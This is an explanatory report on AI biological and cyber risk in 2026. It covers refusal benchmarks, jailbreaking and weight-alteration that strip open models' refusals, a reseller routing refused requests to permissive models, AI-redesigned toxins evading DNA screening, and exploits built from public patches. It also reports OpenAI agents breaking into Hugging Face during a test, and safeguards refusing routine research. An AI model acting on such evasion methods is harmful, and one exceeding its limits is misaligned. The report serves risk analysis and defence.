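OpenAI's framework rates a model as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) quotes the company's concern about helping "people with minimal expertise". A higher level, "Critical", covers helping an expert create a dangerous new threat. OpenAI first treated a product as High in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm.

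Anthropic similarly sets two thresholds. The first concerns known weapons and people with a basic technical background, and the second, called CB-2, concerns novel weapons and experts. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the first threshold. It called the decision precautionary. The protections it lists include real-time conversation filters, later monitoring, payments to outsiders who find weaknesses, and tighter security for the model's weights.

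*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises the companies' assessments of their models by mid-2026. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.5 as High. Anthropic thought Claude Opus 4.8 could plausibly help people with basic training to pursue known weapons, but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Google put Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level, although Gemini 3 Pro had reached the lower "alert" threshold.

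These classifications don't contradict the laboratory trial. The trial asked whether the evidence showed that AI helped, and it didn't. The companies asked whether the evidence excluded serious help, and a confidence interval that reaches 2.62 doesn't do that either. The two kinds of mistake also have very different costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model gives attackers real help, that this help would add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack, and that the attack would kill a million people. The expected toll is then

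0.1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year

The inputs are invented, but a company that thought them roughly right would have good reason to install a filter long before a trial reached statistical significance. The same reasoning doesn't justify every restriction, because a filter that obstructs vaccine research also leads to deaths. And a company can rarely rule out danger altogether, so if it keeps restrictions in place whenever it "cannot rule out" danger, it has no obvious point at which to relax them.

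### What Anthropic found on its own service

Until 2026 almost all public evidence about AI and biological weapons came from tests. That September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. Anthropic believes it was the first private firm to publish such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the names, institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

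In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. They had reached Claude through a service that sold access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. Anthropic banned the accounts in May. The operator was back within days, and later changed the service so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies.

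The second case concerned a plan to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher on its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In the third, someone used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved designing venoms and toxins by computer, largely for medical purposes. The filters didn't stop them either, because Anthropic had built the filters to keep novices away from known weapons.

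All five cases involve trained scientists who already had laboratories, several of them with state support, rather than the lone amateur of the uplift studies. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody declares an intent to build such weapons "in a comic book kind of way". Thousands of people at Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons agency, believed they were doing defensive research, so their questions to a chatbot would also have looked innocent.

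Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account, and some of what the company objects to is evasion of its regional rules, which is not in itself a sign of weapons work. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concludes that developers can't determine intent in technical work with a filter, and that they should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to verified users. Verification would help against anonymous resellers. It would help less against a scientist at a real institution whose government may misuse the research, and it wouldn't stop someone who downloads a model.

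### Refusals in open-weight models

Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio, an organisation that studies ways to prevent pandemics, had 15 specialists write 542 questions. Of these, 398 were dangerous enough that a model should refuse to answer them for ordinary users, and 144 were harmless. The researchers then asked 52 models each question ten times.

| Model | Access | Dangerous questions refused | Harmless questions answered |
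|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | Closed | 67.2% | About 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B | Open-weight | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 33.4% | About 98% or more |

GPT-oss 120B had the highest refusal rate of any open-weight model, while the most permissive model of all refused 5.6% of the time. That model alone answered 95% of the dangerous questions, and adding five others raised the total only to 97.5%, so a person looking for answers would gain little by trying more models. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, so a permissive model that knows little virology is less dangerous than these figures suggest.

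Closed models can also change without notice. When the researchers repeated the test in July, GPT-5.5 had fallen from 67% to 52%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had risen from 46% to 74% and still answered nearly all the harmless questions. A developer can therefore tighten its safeguards substantially without obstructing ordinary biology.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for a leading open model from China. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but far more often, and in more detail, than American ones. CAISI treats this as a minimum for the help a misuser could get, because anyone running the model can remove its refusals. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for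 versions altered in this way.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and treated as High in biology. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2's virology skills, so the comparison does not prove that an open-weight model has crossed OpenAI's threshold. But it makes it likely that people can now download a model that offers roughly the level of help OpenAI thought it prudent to put behind filters. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that strong safeguards on closed models give little practical security if capable open models are permissive.

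Refusals also separate dangerous work from routine work poorly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on routine research tasks and on tasks that concealed a hazard. The safeguards often blocked routine work because it contained alarming words, and they missed many hazards that were in a data file rather than in the request.

### Biological design tools and the screening repair

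Biological design tools are AI models trained on proteins or genetic sequences, rather than mainly on text as chatbots are, and they can propose new proteins or sequences. They are more likely to help an expert do more than to turn a beginner into an expert, because the user still has to make and test the design. In September 2025 scientists in California reported using one such tool, Evo, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked.

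Many of these tools are open-weight. Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the model had still picked up some of the ability this filter was meant to prevent, and that further training could restore some of what was missing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a newer method that alters the weights to make such retraining less effective. Given the record of earlier tamper-resistant safeguards, the method will need testing by people trying to defeat it.

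Design tools can also weaken the screening of DNA orders, which looks for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published a test of this in *Science*. They used freely available tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, so that the sequence changed but the shape, and perhaps the function, stayed the same. They ran the resulting variants, more than 70,000 in all, through the screening software that DNA companies use, and it failed to flag many of them. The work took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many variants would have been harmful.

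The team had found the problem two years earlier and handled it as security researchers handle a software flaw. They told the software makers and government officials in confidence, helped write a fix, and only then published, reserving the most sensitive data for approved researchers. The updated software caught, on average, 97% of the variants most likely to work. The remaining 3% would matter most to an expert with time to try many designs. This is one of the few biological defences that can be improved as fast as software can be patched, but like a patch, it protects only the companies that install it.

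### Screening rules since 2023

Updating screening software has no effect at a company that doesn't screen orders. In 2024, MIT researchers described an experiment in which, with the FBI's knowledge, they sent lightly disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them.

The United States came closest to requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework under which scientists with federal funding would have to buy DNA from companies that screen. In May 2025, days after it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His AI plan that July again called for requiring federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen. Such a rule relies on the government's spending and doesn't cover private buyers.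 A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2026 would have the Commerce Department regulate the sellers directly.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance for companies in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory for companies selling in the European Union, subject to agreement by the European Parliament and the member states. As of early 2026, none of the three had a general legal requirement in force for DNA sellers to screen. This gap is strange because screening costs little compared with controls on AI, has support from people on both sides of the dispute over open models, and works the same way whether an attacker learned from a chatbot or a textbook.

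### Defences against any outbreak

Screening can't stop a virus that comes from nature, a laboratory accident or a hostile state's own equipment. Early detection is one of the defences that work whatever the source. Laboratories usually test for particular diseases, but they can also sequence all the genetic material in a sewage sample and look for new sequences that are becoming more common. If infections double every five days, an outbreak detected 25 days sooner has 1/32 as many cases. Sequencing sewage this way is still expensive, because a new virus makes up a tiny part of the genetic material in it.

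Other measures slow the spread before anyone has a vaccine. If each infected person infects three others on average, an outbreak shrinks once precautions prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Suppose a mask halves the amount of virus an infected person breathes out, and another halves the amount a healthy person breathes in. If everyone wore one, only a quarter of the transmission would remain, and each case would lead to 0.75 new ones instead of three. Real masks vary in effectiveness and people take them off, but governments can stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, and building owners can install better ventilation and air filters. These measures don't require knowing which virus is coming, and they also give some protection against anthrax spores.

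Vaccines and drugs take longer. The first Covid-19 vaccine took 11 months, and an international campaign now aims to cut that time to 100 days. Reaching that target depends on preparing for whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready. Government support for this work is not secure. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, on messenger RNA vaccines. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccines used this technology, which is one of the fastest to adapt to a new virus.

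## AI models that can hack: from restricted release to open weights in 2026

Early access to a dangerous AI model should help defenders more in computing than in biology, because software makers can patch a flaw much faster than scientists can make a vaccine. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models so that defenders could use them first. Less than five months after the first of these models appeared, anyone could download a Chinese model with some of the same abilities.

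### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a 2026 paper by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up, so it kept the model from general release and gave it to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though that figure does not show how many patches were installed.

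The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires completing 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *Frontier AI Models Achieve Dangerous Cyber-Offense Capabilities at Accelerating Pace* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, in three of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so soon after. With only ten runs, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

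AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The two April models then exceeded its projections.

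Some security specialists thought the alarm was excessive. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that Aisle, a security firm with a product to sell, claimed better results from its own system in several tests. If Aisle is right, withholding Mythos protected the public less than Anthropic hoped, because attackers could build something similar from other models.

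OpenAI set similar limits on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the level above High, and that only a small group of testers would have access to its full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, like Glasswing, gives defenders early access to its models.

### How far open-weight models lagged in July

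These programmes help only for as long as attackers lack similar models. In July AISI published its first public estimate of how long that is, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave open and closed models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight normally take a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step network.

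The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. It did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

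| Open-weight model | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Lag on short tasks | Cost per solved task, open and closed | Cost of one network run, open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 | $46 and $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 | $1.19 and $85 |

The prices are striking but should be interpreted carefully. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, which excludes the hardest ones. DeepSeek's very cheap network run also got less far than a Claude model that was not at the frontier when that model was released. AISI calculated the costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other suppliers.

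A lag in time can be converted into a rough difference in ability. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is L months behind can handle tasks

2^(−L / 4.7)

times as long. For a lag of four to seven months, that is between 36% and 55% of the frontier length. For six to ten months it is between 23% and 41%. Open models had therefore moved closer, but they still failed at many tasks that the best closed models could do.

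AISI lists several weaknesses in its study. Nobody defends the simulated network, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute has only a few such networks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one. When a model stalls, the researchers can't tell whether it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. They didn't tune the open models for the tests, so they probably underestimated those models' abilities slightly. The results came from models that matched the frontier of February, before Mythos Preview, so they couldn't show how soon an open model would make the jump that Mythos Preview made.

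Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it significantly less capable than the latest closed models, but The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing.

### GLM-5.3 and the length of the buffer

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and selected security firms tried the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai still published the weights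 after the two weeks.

These weights came out around 28 August, about 143 days (4.7 months) after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own delay accounts for two weeks of that gap. Whether the adaptation buffer ended then depends on what one measures.

| Ability | When open-weight models matched Mythos Preview | Length of the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities in targeted tests | GLM-5.2, mid-June | About 10 weeks |
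| Building complete exploits for a browser component | GLM-5.3, late August | About 20 weeks |
| Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests | Not yet with GLM-5.3 | More than 20 weeks |

The shortest estimate comes from tests described in *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026), in which GLM-5.2 found flaws about as well as Mythos. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, so these tests are a poor measure of when attackers caught up.

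The middle estimate is based largely on Anthropic's tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance, on a benchmark built from 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of tasks on a harder internal test and Mythos at 6%, while Kimi K3 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, completed none. Neither test shows whether GLM-5.3 could get through a whole company network as Mythos Preview did.

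In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reaches a different answer using an Epoch AI index that combines several tests. GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, which would be January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both results can be right if Z.ai's training improved exploit writing more than other hacking skills.

Closed models had also improved. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but much worse at building exploits (54.4% against 78.0%) (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). In September, a defender with Mythos 5 therefore still had a better tool than an attacker with GLM-5.3, even if attackers had caught up with the April model.

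Anthropic has reasons to stress the danger of a rival's free product, particularly as it prepares to sell shares. But CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's finding about the safeguards also matches what researchers have found for other open models. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. After they altered GLM-5.3's weights, it refused only 6% of harmful requests.

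Tom's Hardware objects that running an altered copy takes enormous computing power. This would stop a teenager with a home computer, but it would be less of an obstacle for a criminal group that can rent servers. Many attackers may not need an altered copy, because companies sell access to the original.

### Exploits built from published fixes

Epoch AI tested what an attacker with little money could do by renting GLM-5.3 (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The test focused on the Firefox browser's patch gap, the period when a fix is public but users have not yet received it. Firefox often has such a gap because it is open-source, meaning that anyone can read its code. The researchers gave the model only what was public when each version came out and asked it to work out the flaw from the fix.

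GLM-5.3 broke into all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took 12. Each success cost about $1,000. None of the companies that supplied the model refused the requests or blocked the account.

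The low price excludes a good deal of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including building a realistic practice environment. They spent about the same on Google Chrome and never got in. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a further, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla, Firefox's maker. Mozilla patched it on 27 October. An attacker starting from nothing would have paid far more than $1,000 for the first success, but much less for each one after that.

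Unlike WannaCry's victims, who had 59 days to install a patch, Firefox users in this experiment had no chance to protect themselves, because the exploit was ready before the update was. The remedy is to shorten the wait. Suppose that programmers publish fixes evenly through a release cycle of C days, that users get all of them at the end, and that an attacker needs E days to build an exploit from each. The average time that users are exposed to a given fix is then

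(C − E)² / 2C

If attackers need two days to build an exploit, a four-week release cycle leaves users exposed for about 12 days and a weekly cycle for 1.8 days. If they need only 12 hours, the weekly figure rises to three days. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates every week, which greatly shortens the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. Ament and colleagues therefore also advise programmers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them.

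Private fixes work less well once a model can read compiled software. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out flaws by comparing versions of Windows, whose source code is not public. Ament and colleagues haven't tested open-weight models on this, but they expect the problem to get worse.

### The October vulnerabilities

While Epoch AI was running these experiments, software makers disclosed so many serious flaws in one week that people in the security industry called the month "Black October". The two most alarming were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and could let an outsider take over a server without a password.

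PHP's developers had seen signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing problems found in a security audit. Nobody knew how to attack it then, and each proposed fix risked breaking other software, so the work stalled. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* and Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) retell the developers' account of what followed. The security firm Hacktron and Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over* give the dates of the attacks.

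| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack, and OpenAI independently reports the same cause |
| 24 August | The security firm Wiz reports another way to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further one |
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to use the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers spread on public forums |
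| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of the attack working |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes repaired versions early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day ahead of its plan |
| 22 October | Cloudflare, which protects many websites, has seen millions of attempts |
| 26 October | CISA lists both flaws as exploited, and researchers report 24 hacked firewalls |

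PHP's developers had given distributors the patches in advance so that all users could update at the same moment, which required everyone who knew to stay quiet. A consultant who posted the reference numbers later apologised and said his contact had told him there was no embargo (Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*). Chainguard's chief executive defended his decision to publish, which he made after talking to several other researchers. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames competition among security firms to break the news, and points out that the rules for keeping such secrets are voluntary.

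This is close to the unilateralist's curse. If 50 organisations have a patch early and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Sharing the patch with fewer organisations would make a leak less likely, but would leave more users waiting for a fix.

After the leak, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to consider disconnecting any system they couldn't fix immediately, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and Australia's cybersecurity agency took websites offline. Much of the known disruption therefore came from organisations taking systems offline as a precaution.

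Attackers had to adapt the exploit to each target, which is probably why few attempts succeeded. In the best-documented campaign, reported by the security firm Dream Research, they broke into 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Palo Alto's own researchers verified the attackers' tools and results. In mid-November, ITPro reported that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, although some victims may not have known yet that they had been attacked.

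What happened before the patch is less clear. Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, said nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix came out (Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*). But somebody tried the flaws against Amazon's decoys four days before the fix. Her statement may still be accurate, since an attempt against a decoy is not a break-in. Amazon doesn't know how whoever made the attempt learned of the flaws.

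The month's other flaws had mixed results, according to Hacktron's tally:

- Plex, which makes software for home media servers, had released its patch in early August. Attackers began installing programs that mine cryptocurrency on unpatched servers on 17 October, a day after a researcher described the flaws in public.
- GitLab, a service where programmers store code, patched a flaw with the highest possible severity score on 21 October, and nobody has reported an attack that used it. Attackers did try a related flaw that GitLab had patched nine days earlier.
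- Brotli, a Google program that decompresses web data, received a patch on 21 October. CISA listed the flaw as exploited six days later, but few details are public. One firm copied an attacker's attempt 50 times in its laboratory, and it failed every time.
- eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, had issued certificates with weak keys. Chrome blocked the keys within two hours of the report, and nobody has confirmed any misuse.

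### Which models found the flaws, and which could use them

The PHP discoveries came from people using closed models. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that Calif used OpenAI's frontier models under its "Patch the Planet" programme, while Wiz used its own models. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* names the OpenAI model as GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators also used Claude Mythos and an OpenAI tool called Daybreak Red to check reports and confirm that attacks worked.

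AI didn't do this alone. The security consultant Daniel Card told ITPro that a human had decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. But Wiz's researchers said that turning an old weakness like this into an attack took a chain of steps near the limit of human ability, and that frontier models had made this much easier. PHP's developers had set the problem aside in 2024 partly because they knew of no way to attack it. The lack of a known attack is no longer a safe reason to delay a fix.

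The evidence doesn't show that open-weight models caused the October wave, although it came seven weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Calif and OpenAI reported the PHP attack on 11 August, before Z.ai had announced the model. When Hacktron tested whether models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target, closed frontier models did it in hours, but the open models it tested never managed it. Dream Research found signs of AI tools on the firewall attackers' servers, but no direct evidence that AI had written their exploit.

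This doesn't rule out the use of open models either. Attackers rarely disclose which model they used, and a person running a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. In August, Dream reported that hackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model act on its own. Open-source agents can also run closed models, so the attack may not have involved an open model.

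### More discoveries than people to fix them

The defenders' shortage of staff may have mattered more in October than the attackers' models. Calif started its audit of PHP 16 weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing and a month before GLM-5.3's weights came out. After Calif reported the attack, PHP's developers made the repair their top priority and still needed 71 days. Z.ai's two-week delay was far too short for such work.

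The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team in May, but AI had also increased the developers' workload. Between July and October they disclosed 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The developers also admitted that their organisation had failed in 2024, when nobody had the authority to choose between competing fixes.

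Patches then have to reach users. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines with the PHP flaws fell by about two-thirds in the first week, yet nearly half of the affected organisations still had at least one such machine. About 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the developers no longer supported. Many people don't know that they run PHP, because it is built into a firewall or another product. On 28 October the Dutch cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products for the flaws. It listed 218 as confirmed vulnerable, 144 as fixed and 354 as under investigation.

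AI can reduce some of this work. Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects with its model. On 22 October, Anthropic said it had checked more than 100 widely used programs with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to determine whether software meets a written specification. The checks found bugs that trillions of ordinary test runs had missed. Sundararajan, who works on such methods, warns that a proof is only as good as the specification, and people still have to judge whether that says what they meant. She also objects that AI companies can profit from selling protection against dangers their own products create.

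Even with these tools, a hospital still has to decide to replace an old server. During the October scramble, Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, urged security managers to ask their boards for help with "the basics", not for AI. He thought defenders needed to hold out for about 18 months. He didn't explain that figure, which is nearly four times the buffer between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

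In April, Anthropic and two commentators warned of serious harm if a model like Mythos Preview spread. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected "chaos", because attackers would have unpatched flaws to exploit in almost all software.

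Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, disputed these warnings in early October. He argued that little had changed even though GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in danger. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this claim but said he was nervous. He thought "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry looks after its software.

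Lambert is right that the worst predictions haven't come true. Two months after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had linked an open-weight model to an attack on the scale of WannaCry. He also points out that an exploit is one step among several. A criminal using the Firefox attack, for instance, must still get victims to visit the page and then profit from their files. Smeets made the same point about military hacking, and it held up in October.

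His comparison between GLM-5.3 in August and Mythos in April is weaker. By August defenders had spent 20 weeks with Mythos and had found thousands of flaws. An open release in April would have given attackers and defenders the model at the same time, and attackers don't have to wait for anyone to install a patch. The evidence so far therefore doesn't show whether the calm after August came because the restricted release worked, because the danger was never so great, or because attackers are slow to adopt new tools. Two months is also a short trial, since criminals were still using the NSA's EternalBlue to break into unpatched computers more than a year after it leaked.

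Lambert also thinks open models help to balance attack and defence. Z.ai made a similar case, saying the world needed "an open shield", and claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too.

The best example is the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test that went wrong, and its staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate. Axios reports that safeguards on American models had blocked the staff's requests for help, while The Stack blames government restrictions on access to Anthropic's newest models. Either way, rules meant to stop attackers kept Hugging Face from using the best tools for its investigation.

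That is a strong argument for letting more defenders into programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak, and for verifying their identities quickly in an emergency, but a weaker one for publishing the most capable weights immediately. In the PHP case, defenders found the attack first because they had better models than the public. If the same models had been public in July, criminals could have searched PHP's code during the 71 days its developers spent on the repair.

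## What one government can do alone and what needs agreement

The US government can regulate the American models that refused to help Hugging Face investigate the July break-in, but it has little power over the Chinese model that Hugging Face used instead. A government can give orders to companies that operate on its territory or want to sell there. A foreign company that publishes its model's weights may need nothing from that government. The table compares the main measures available in late 2026.

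| Measure | Whom it reaches | Which other states must join | What it buys | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on developers | Companies that are based in the country or sell there | None | Better filters, monitoring and incident reports for rented models | Paperwork, and refusals of some honest requests | A company outside the law's reach publishes its weights |
| Early access for verified defenders | Attackers who lack a comparable model | None | Weeks or months to find and fix flaws | Defenders who don't qualify have to wait | Another developer releases a similar model |
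| Tests before release | Developers that submit their models | None, for domestic models | A warning, and time to fix the model | Slower releases | The tests miss an ability, or the developer doesn't take part |
| Duties on download sites and hosting companies | People who get a published model from them | None at first | More effort for unskilled attackers | Researchers lose some useful models | The files move to sites abroad |
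| Delay or ban on publishing dangerous weights | Everyone who would have downloaded them | Every state with a capable developer | Months, perhaps a year or two | Less competition, research and privacy | One developer publishes |
| Treaty limiting training | Developers of new frontier models | Every state with large clusters or chip factories | Possibly years | The benefits of better models, and intrusive inspection | Secret training, or methods that need fewer chips |

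### Duties on developers

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Open-weight developers are exempt from most of the paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models above that threshold must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order a model off the market.

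A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recommends that open-weight developers concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the businesses that build on their models, because nobody can monitor a model once it is published.

The threshold can miss efficient models. By the usual rule of thumb, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the EU limit, although it was among the best open-weight models of its time. The Commission can also designate individual models, but it would probably do so only after they had appeared. Ordering a published model off the European market would stop law-abiding companies from using it but leave the copies on everyone else's computers.

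In the United States, AI developers' legal duties come mainly from the states. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law lets officials block a release. Both put very little burden on honest users and give the public some evidence about how the largest companies behave. However, a smaller company can publish a dangerous model without being subject to the main duties.

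Six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord has no legal force, and no Chinese developer signed it.

### Tests before release

In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. The order also calls for a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones need the review, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. Such a test is useful for a closed model because the developer can still add filters or postpone the launch.

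On 4 August, White House officials told American companies that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nobody can reverse the release of these models. American officials can still test a Chinese model once it is public, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. Hospitals and software makers can then learn what to expect from the model, but they get no extra time to prepare.

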